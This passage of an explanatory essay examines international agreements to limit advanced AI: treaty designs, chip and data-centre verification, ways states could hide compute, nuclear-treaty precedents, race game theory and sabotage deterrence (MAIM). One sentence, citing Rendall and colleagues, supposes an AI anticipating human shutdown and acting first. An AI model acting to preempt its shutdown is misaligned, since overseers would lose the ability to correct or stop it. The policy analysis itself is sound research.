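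The example also leaves out faster ways to cheat. A country could hide 100,000 chips and finish the run in about 290 days with today's algorithms, or it could start from an existing model. It could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres, where a million H100-class chips would finish the run in 29 days. The other countries would know at once, but they would have only those 29 days, plus however long the cheating country took to turn its model into power, to respond.

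### What the proposals would limit

Some proposals would have countries build advanced AI together, while others would stop or limit its development. The 2023 plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would do both, with a single shared project and a moratorium on all others. People often suggest a laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre that European governments fund jointly, or an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Forethought prefers Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. It thinks Intelsat is a better model for AGI than CERN because AGI will have mainly commercial uses.

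Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard limits on the number of computing operations that go into an AI system and the speed at which it runs. MIRI's draft sets much lower numerical caps and would also restrict research.

| Design | What it limits | Who inspects | How it answers a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | All advanced AI outside the consortium | Member states, each enforcing the moratorium | Largely unspecified |
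| CERN-like laboratory | Nothing outside the laboratory | Nobody, unless members add inspections | Loss of access to shared work |
| IAEA-like inspectorate | Whatever a separate treaty forbids | International inspectors | A report to member governments or the UN Security Council, as in nuclear cases |
| Intelsat model | Little; members invest in a common system | Members oversee the common system | Loss of a share in the system |
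| Aguirre's limits | 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 a second | National regulators, with help from chipmakers and controls on the chips | Penalties under national law, and chips that stop working without a licence |
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10^24 operations, large unmonitored clusters and some research | A joint technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks | Diplomacy, then sanctions, then disruption of the project |

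A CERN or an Intelsat for AI would give members a reason to stay, but it wouldn't prevent breakout, because anyone who preferred to compete still could. The Soviet Union, for example, never joined the original Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

MAGIC deals with competition by leaving only one project, but its members would have to check that nobody was running another, so they would need the same inspections a ban would. The laboratory would also need a host country, which could seize it. That country would then have the world's best model and the computers to run it, and its breakout time could be close to zero. *A Narrow Path*, another plan for a single international developer, would face the same difficulty. Aguirre endorses that plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

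Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with that many operations, whereas MIRI's cap would have forbidden between 50 and 100 existing models by the middle of that year. A lower cap forbids more models, but it leaves a margin between breaking the rules and reaching superintelligence. The hidden cluster in the illustration would pass MIRI's limit in three days and still be almost eight years short of 10^27 operations. Anyone who detected it would have grounds to act long before the danger was acute.

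MIRI's draft also covers small clusters. Countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. Developers would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10^22 operations. An unmonitored set of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach that threshold and two years to reach 10^24.

To limit progress in algorithms, MIRI's draft agreement would ban research on general AI methods but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. MIRI says only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The research ban would be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a new algorithm can be written down in a notebook and one good idea can be worth years of ordinary progress. By one estimate,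 the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

Aguirre would let research continue and lower his caps on computing as needed, but he admits that if progress is fast, a cap "would not be a useful one for very long". His plan would probably gain time, while MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

### What inspectors can check now

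Governments could start inspecting declared data centres with existing methods, but they can't yet tell with confidence from a distance what a rival's chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 monitoring and control mechanisms by how close they are to use and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. The table also draws on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) for the methods that rely on people.

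| Method | How it works | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | People visit, count chips and check equipment | Usable now | Takes many inspectors, who can't watch everything |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Analysts look for heavy, steady power use and large cooling systems | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
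| Chip register | Officials track each chip from factory to destruction | Possible soon | Doesn't find chips that someone has already hidden |
| Location checks | Servers time a chip's signed reply, which can't travel faster than light | Possible soon | A well-equipped state might fake the replies |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | No working prototype | Years of development |
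| Proof of training | The developer saves snapshots, and inspectors rerun parts of the work | Early research | No method yet that is both secure and efficient |
| Hardware off-switch | The chip stops unless someone renews its licence | Designs only | Few states would let a rival hold the switch |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | People reveal what their employers are hiding | Usable now | Fails if the people involved are few and loyal |

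Counting chips is the simplest of these tasks. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest giving each chip a unique identifier so that inspectors can confirm that the right ones are present. The inspectors would then compare a data centre's expected power use with its actual use, and a large difference could reveal undeclared chips.

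Checking what the chips are computing is harder. A company may be allowed to answer customers' questions with an old model but not to train a new one, and both uses run on the same hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre as short codes that can't later be changed undetected. If inspectors asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the codes. Neither country would have to trust the other's processors, but the method wouldn't cover undeclared data centres.

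On-chip mechanisms would make inspections less intrusive, but they may come too late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and 4 more years before enough chips have them, or five and a half to eight years in total. The case for a treaty is based on superintelligence being only a few years away. MIRI thinks governments could refit existing chips in one or two years, once the technology was ready and they knew where the chips were. In either case, a treaty signed soon would have to rely mostly on human inspectors in data centres.

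If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, they can fall back on a cruder method, which is to have it switched off and check that it stays off. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a treaty that permits some uses. But it would be much more disruptive, because customers would lose the AI they already use, and governments would be less likely to sign.

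Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence agencies. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and a site nobody knows about has no taps or sensors. Baker and colleagues also warn that people can probably still get around the technical layers, because nobody has built and tested many of them.

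Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work, such as weather forecasting, for AI training. If these false alarms were common, governments would either ignore real warnings or wrongly accuse each other of cheating.

Inspections could also make spying easier. Aschenbrenner worries that China will steal American models, and a treaty would bring Chinese inspectors into the buildings that hold them. MIRI's draft would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices away, but it concedes that verification might still leak secrets. American companies would have more to lose from leaks than Chinese ones, since their models are better and more of them are secret.

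### Chips that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into controlling chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

New chips are comparatively easy to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government couldn't hide a factory for frontier chips today. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the parties to an agreement could stop production there.

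A country could hide chips before it signs an agreement. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't always reveal where they are.

How easy a cluster is to find depends mainly on its size:

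- *10,000 H100s* use about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Satellites should usually find them if nobody has tried to hide them.
- *1,000 H100s* can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.
- *100 H100s* fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The estimate for satellites depends on one analysis. Its program spotted every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that deliberately conceals a site may be able to hide 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out 100,000, although hiding that many would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could put the chips under the sea, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy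 such sites would be to detect.

The million unaccounted-for chips are less alarming than they sound because they would be hard to use in secret. Housed together, they would use about a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as the largest data centre in operation in September 2026, and satellites would be unlikely to miss a site that size. Spread over a thousand buildings, they would be much harder to find, but the owner would need a way to train one model across slow connections. Developers are getting better at this. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

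Algorithmic progress also makes the search harder. In the illustration, 10,000 chips need 7.9 years to complete the run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, about 1,100 chips could do the same run in the same time two years later, and about 120 after four years. Inspectors would then be looking for something the size of a shipping container rather than a building with cooling towers. A treaty that doesn't limit research might therefore become unverifiable before the end of the decade, even if it was verifiable when signed.

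### After a breach

Detecting a violation helps only if somebody acts on it, and researchers have written much less about enforcement than about detection. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover what happens after inspectors find a violation. MIRI's draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and lets countries escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Sanctions can take years to change a government's mind, so they would work against an 80-day breakout only if the threat of them deterred it. A faster response means sabotage or force, and threatening either may provoke the conflict that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

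The draft tries to make a quick response possible in other ways. It would concentrate chips in a small number of declared sites, which other countries could watch and, if necessary, disable. Its suggested standard is that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. The parties could also cap the production of new chips, so that no party stockpiles them and then leaves the agreement.

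The safest version would destroy most AI chips and close the factories that make them. MIRI thinks a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving plenty of time to respond. The drafters decided against this to keep today's AI available. They hope that good inspections and a credible threat of enforcement will be enough. In effect, they accept a shorter breakout time so that more governments might sign.

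It is also unclear who would decide that a breach had occurred. An executive council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would approve surprise inspections. Its decisions would need the consent of both, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Refusing would be suspicious, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as itself a violation. But the other country would then have to act on suspicion without proof.

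### Three precedents

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and objected to losing its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

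The Baruch Plan failed partly over the order of the steps. The United States wanted inspections before it gave up its atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union didn't want to stop its own programme and open its territory while the United States was still armed. A deal on AI could easily stall in the same way. China might refuse to freeze development while American models are better, and the United States might refuse to give up its lead before it could inspect Chinese data centres. MIRI's draft avoids Baruch's fight over the veto by letting both the United States and China keep theirs, but that makes it harder to punish either of them for breaking the agreement.

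The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a more encouraging case. It has 191 parties, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons haven't. The treaty shows that states will accept intrusive inspections and an unequal bargain if they get enough in return. In this case, they got help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build a bomb.

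The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has sometimes failed to detect violations and sometimes failed to stop them once detected. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the sites Iraq had declared. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the country's declarations didn't add up. Other governments had more than a decade of warning but still failed to stop it from testing a bomb in 2006, three years after it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The treaty survived both failures because one more nuclear state doesn't automatically dominate the rest. MIRI thinks a treaty on superintelligence couldn't survive even one such failure.

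The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped create it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and told British intelligence about the programme. Russia's president admitted to it in 1992.

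This is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that a government will sign a treaty and cheat on a massive scale. It is also evidence that a secret this large eventually gets out, because someone who knows about it talks. But Western governments waited well over a decade for that, which would be far too long for AI. And since the convention had no inspectors, its failure is weak evidence of how a treaty with inspectors would fare.

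### Chips, software and uranium

Aguirre compares advanced chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very difficult to make. In some ways chips are easier to control. They could be built to report their location and to work only with a licence, which is impossible with uranium. Chips also go out of date, so if inspectors track every new one, a hidden stockpile becomes more outdated each year and its owner can't replace the parts that fail.

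In other ways, limits on AI are harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on physics and has changed only modestly with better designs, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI model keeps falling. Enriching uranium can leave traces that inspectors find years later by swabbing surfaces, but a finished training run leaves no such traces if the operator deletes the records. Few civilian activities need weapons-grade uranium, while hospitals, banks and weather services all have good reasons to own fast chips.

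The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for software, because a thief who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as he likes, and the victim may not notice the theft. Controls on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. MIRI therefore wants to halt development before anyone trains such a model. Afterwards, inspectors would have to watch every computer that could run a copy, and they could not recover weights that had been published.

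## How rivals respond to each other

Inspectors can count a rival's chips, but governments have to guess what its leaders intend to do with them, often from what the rival is building. The result can be a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. Those states then take steps of their own, which seem to confirm the first state's fears.

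The political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma in a 1978 article. Summarising it in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps writes that states assume the worst when they can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and may attack early because they fear facing a stronger enemy later. She thinks this uncertainty led to the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

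AI probably makes the dilemma worse, because the same data centre can answer customers' questions or help plan a war. Suppose the United States moved its best AI researchers to a guarded site and kept their results secret, simply to prevent theft. This would look to Chinese intelligence officers much like the start of a secret weapons programme. Kreps also points out that private companies lead much of the most advanced work, and that their timelines and incentives can differ from their governments'. So a company's misstep could set off a crisis that neither government wanted.

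In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Members would use distinct hardware, watermarks that others could verify, or special safety protocols. Companies might join to earn more from government customers or to keep access to profitable markets. Such a cartel could help with drones and targeting software, but a system that automates AI research isn't military in the ordinary sense, even though a rival would have more reason to fear it than a drone.

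### How a forecast can make itself true

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who complained that the commission gave no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz warns that if Congress followed the advice, it might start the race that the commission thought was already under way.

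An AI race could start without anybody lying or behaving foolishly. American officials who expect China to race might fund a crash programme as insurance. Chinese officials might see the money, the secrecy and the speeches about winning, be unable to tell insurance from a bid for dominance, and fund their own programme. The Americans might then point to the Chinese programme as proof that they were right, and spend more.

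After people acted on the forecast, nobody could tell from the Chinese programme alone whether they had made the forecast come true or it had been correct all along. China's earlier actions are better evidence.

However, a security dilemma exists only if both governments mainly want to be safe. If China would try to dominate its rivals whatever the United States did, American restraint wouldn't reassure anyone and would only lose the United States time. Chinese officials have to consider the same possibility about the United States.

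### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It uses these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, skill matters much more than taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
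- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. With probability s, its AI works as intended, and the winner gets a payoff of 1 while every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the front-runner's lead, Δ, determines how careful it can be. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, where s is the front-runner's safety. Its average payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the front-runner win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the front-runner chooses that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the front-runner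 accepts a 70% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut the risk to 40%.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. Lowering safety also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that value exceeds 1.

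Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for a few illustrative values.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
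| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The comparisons are useful, but the percentages mean little because nobody can measure how much skill matters (µ) or the enmity between teams (e). The risk always falls when enmity falls or skill matters more. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too, which is an argument for merging laboratories. But if a merger cut the number of teams from five to two and made the remaining rival more hostile, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at about 67%, assuming everyone knew everyone's capability.

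Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, with one exception. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams that don't know where they stand choose a middling level of caution, whereas a front-runner that learns the race is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates the case for inspections, which would show each side how close the other is. But secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that reduces enmity. In the third row, where enmity is low, full openness is safer than private knowledge.

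### Which game the rivals are playing

Teams in that model cannot drop out or agree to slow down. To see when governments would do either, suppose for illustration that two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. A safe win is worth 1, a shared outcome 0.7 and a disaster 0. If both hold back, they share the outcome, with a 5% risk of disaster. If both race, the risk is 50% and each has an even chance of winning.

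The game also depends on how much a rival's safe win would be worth and how likely a disaster is if only one country races. If these values are, for example, 0.2 and 20%, mutual restraint is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 to each country, and mutual racing is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.30. A country that races alone gets 0.80, while one that holds back alone gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| Rival's safe win | Risk if one races alone | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
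|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.665 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.665 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.30 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.665 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.375 | Chicken |
| 0.2 (suicide race) | 90%, and 95% if both race | 0.665 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Stag hunt with little temptation |
| 0.2 (healthy lead, for the leader) | 10% for the leader, 20% for the rival, and 20% if both race | 0.665 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 | Racing is best |

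In the *prisoner's dilemma*, both countries race and end up with less than half of what they would have gained from restraint. In the *stag hunt*, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, trust is enough to keep a deal.

In a game of *chicken*, each country wants to race if the other holds back, but would rather lose safely than have both race. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. A speech about winning whatever the risk could then be a bluff, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it could be a sincere plan.

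With these numbers, a country gains by cheating, or racing while its rival holds back, only if the risk of an accident is below 33.5%, however bad it would be to lose. If the rival is already racing, the best response also depends on how the country values the rival's victory. At a 20% risk, it should race back if it values a safe win by the rival at less than about 0.45, and otherwise let the rival go ahead. A senator who describes Chinese dominance as the end of freedom can therefore change how officials respond to a rival's racing by lowering the value they place on its victory. A laboratory that publishes evidence that its model broke the rules can make them less willing to race by raising their estimate of the risk.

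The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts it at 40% and Beijing at 20%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington will then race too, because its expected payoff is 0.30 if it races and 0.12 if it holds back. Since one optimistic government is enough to ruin a deal, evidence about accidents has to persuade both, which is a good reason to share it with a rival.

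Even in a stag hunt, a country can need considerable trust in its rival to hold back. In the second row, it loses 0.18 by holding back if its rival races, but gains only 0.065 if they both hold back. It therefore needs to be about 73% sure that its rival will hold back too. If the risk of racing alone rose to 60%, it would need to be only about 45% sure.

A promise won't provide that confidence, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines *costly signals*, actions a government would be less likely to take if it didn't mean what it said. One kind is "tying hands", where a government arranges to incur a penalty if it breaks its word. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any penalty greater than 0.135 for racing alone would remove the temptation and turn the game into a stag hunt. *Demonstrating Restraint* also considers building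 restraint into the technology, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American models follow. A rival would still need a way to check which rules the models were following.

### The suicide race and the healthy lead

In a passage Mateusz quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that a Western bid for dominance virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He thinks the risks are too high for the usual comparison with an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He calls this competition a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line.

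The fourth row represents Tegmark's view, with the risk at 90% if one country races alone and 95% if both race. A country that expects its rival to race gains almost nothing by racing too (0.03 instead of 0.02), and it gives up a great deal if the rival would have held back. It should hold back if there is even a 2% chance that its rival will. If Tegmark is right about the danger, a deal needs very little trust, but both governments have to agree that he is right.

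A second security dilemma could arise between people and the AI itself. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people might want to shut down an AI before it became too powerful to stop, and that the AI might anticipate this. Each side could then have a reason to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead amounts to a claim that the United States can change the numbers. In the last row, the leader wins nine times out of ten even if both countries race, and it uses its spare time to reduce the risk from 50% to 20%. A two-sided race is then worth about 0.74 to the leader, more than it would get from a deal. The race is worth only about 0.22 to China, but that is still more than the 0.18 China would get by holding back alone.

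The result depends on the lead surviving China's reaction. If a Chinese crash programme made the race even again, the payoff would fall back to 0.30. The United States should therefore prefer racing to a deal only if it is at least about 84% confident of keeping its lead. Aschenbrenner would reject this comparison because he doesn't think a deal would hold. In that case, the alternative to racing is holding back alone, which is worth 0.16, so racing is clearly better.

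A country that is behind may also be tempted to gamble. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the 2013 model to two states that can either race or pause. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced, and allow for a catastrophe being worse than losing. In one of the four possible "worlds" they find, both states pause, and in another, both race. In the third, which they call Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In the fourth, Subversion, the front-runner can pause, but the laggard tries to overtake it.

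Their formulas show how such a gamble could look to the laggard. Suppose the front-runner's lead is twice as large as the boost a country gets from racing, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about who is able to build superintelligence. In that case, the front-runner should pause even if the laggard races. If the front-runner pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from about 5% to about 18%. The laggard would therefore race unless it thought losing control was about four times as bad as winning was good.

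If the two states are evenly matched, mutual restraint becomes stable when losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Either state would pause on its own only when losing control is about 9 times as bad as winning is good. More doubt about the technology lowers the first threshold to about 0.8. In this model, confidence that superintelligence is within reach therefore makes racing more attractive. People who spread that forecast to win support for a treaty could make one harder to reach, unless they also persuade governments that the danger is great.

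Roussel and colleagues think official concern about losing control is growing, which would make a moratorium more likely. All the government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its co-authors, Dung and Aguirre, had already argued against a race. The paper does show that restraint can be in a state's own interest, but this conclusion depends on how bad that state thinks a catastrophe would be.

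### Threatening sabotage

A state that can rely on neither trust nor a lead might try to stop its rival by force. Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation, but a country that loses a race to superintelligence may be unable to retaliate, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes. So a state would have to carry out its threat before anyone won the race.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence through the threat of sabotage. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. The sabotage might start with covert operations that spoil training runs and go as far as attacks on data centres. Because each power could do this to the others, none would dare to make an open bid for superintelligence. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured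 AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

In Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, the closest comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM likewise aims to prevent something from being built, and its authors hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement based on verification. For it to work, several things must be true:

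- States regard a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival.
- They can tell such a bid from ordinary AI work early enough to act.
- They can do enough damage to stop it or set it back a long way.
- The rival believes they will attack if it goes ahead, and that they will leave it alone if it doesn't.

The third condition is probably the easiest to meet today. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have weak security, and that the supply chain for AI chips is fragile. To make the standoff less dangerous, they want states to agree on a graduated set of responses that starts with mild ones, to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and to allow some inspection. Superintelligence Strategy also recommends building data centres far from cities.

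In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney find it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. The difference matters because states might sabotage one another without producing a stable peace. They assess it as a prediction and doubt it, because AI lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence work, such as clear red lines and easily attributed attacks.

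Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND ask why the threat would deter anybody. They argue that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this objection holds if sabotage merely returns both countries to mutual restraint. A lone racer would then risk nothing, since it would get 0.80 if it succeeded and 0.665 if it didn't. But sabotage could also bring extra losses, such as wasted billions or a dangerous crisis. To deter the racer, these losses would have to exceed 0.135 if sabotage works half the time, but only 0.015 if it works nine times out of ten. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

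Whether states could detect a rival's bid for superintelligence is a harder problem. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, that spies would watch chips and data centres but might miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in this way. Spies could also mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has started such a bid, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false.

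Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that agreed rules and inspections would at least improve the intelligence. This is a fair defence of their recommendations, but it doesn't much support the prediction that states will be deterred, because a country that expects to be attacked over false alarms gains less by holding back.

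Timing is also a problem. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems build the next generation with little human help. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections superintelligence would take months or years to follow, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

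An earlier threshold for acting against a rival's AI development would be harder to set than they suggest. Anthropic estimates that its AI already leads 26% of the company's research, and there was no obvious day on which ordinary work became a threat. A state that acted at 26% would be attacking a business that sells software to that state's own citizens, but waiting for 100% might be too late.

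The last objection is that sabotage could start a war. Arnold describes how each side might reason: they will attack if they think we're close to superintelligence, so we should attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance to be aggression and sabotage to be self-defence. They also say that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. That seems inconsistent with their escalation ladder, which uses mild sabotage to warn a rival to stop. If the rival's engineers blame a ruined training run on a software bug, they won't know they have been warned. If they blame another country, their government could retaliate against the wrong one.

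RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects in ways that might look like a drastic escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it achieves less. Their proposal is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

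Whether it is better for data centres to be vulnerable or resilient depends on which danger is greater. Well-protected data centres make everyone safer if the main danger is that a frightened government attacks too soon. But if the main danger is that someone builds a superintelligence nobody can control, the same protection would make the project harder to stop. And since a rival can't tell why a country is protecting its data centres, resilience could trigger the security dilemma again.

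### Whether a faster race would be safer

Most of these writers want more time, whereas Kreps thinks a faster, more open race might be safer because rivals would spend less time guessing what the others can do. She also expects AGI itself to help, and imagines it as a system for modelling crises that could show leaders how a blockade might affect their own economy, or how a rival would probably interpret a military exercise. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on ways to test them and compare results. Rendall and colleagues also accept that AGI could help monitor arms control and let countries make binding commitments, but they fear that a race would do more harm.

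Kreps's proposal relies heavily on the assumptions that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see roughly how capable each other's models are. Halving a two-year wait would remove only one year of uncertainty, compared with ten for a 20-year wait, and would leave a year less for safety work when it mattered most. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's shorter forecast therefore has much less to gain from her proposal.

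Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes the opposite case in the same collection. He expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and he thinks competition already makes companies careless. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

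Kreps and Brundage have partly different concerns. Kreps wants to prevent an accidental war, while Brundage mainly wants to prevent accidents and misuse. Openness could reduce the risk of such a war but increase the risks that concern Brundage, since in the 2013 model a front-runner takes fewer precautions when it can see that a rival is close behind. If the rivals are less hostile, openness does less damage and can even make the race safer.

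Openness is also hard to achieve. Kreps acknowledges that it poses its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. She hopes rivals could begin with small steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use, which reveal activity without exposing a model's design.

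## How security language and analogies shape the options

When two rival governments compete, each one's best move depends on how bad it thinks losing would be and how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Few officials can judge either for themselves, so they rely on essays, speeches and historical comparisons, usually from people who favor a particular policy.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

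In what scholars call *securitisation*, a speaker with some authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value. If the relevant audience agrees, the government can take measures that it couldn't normally justify, such as confining people to their homes during the Covid pandemic or holding terrorism suspects without trial.

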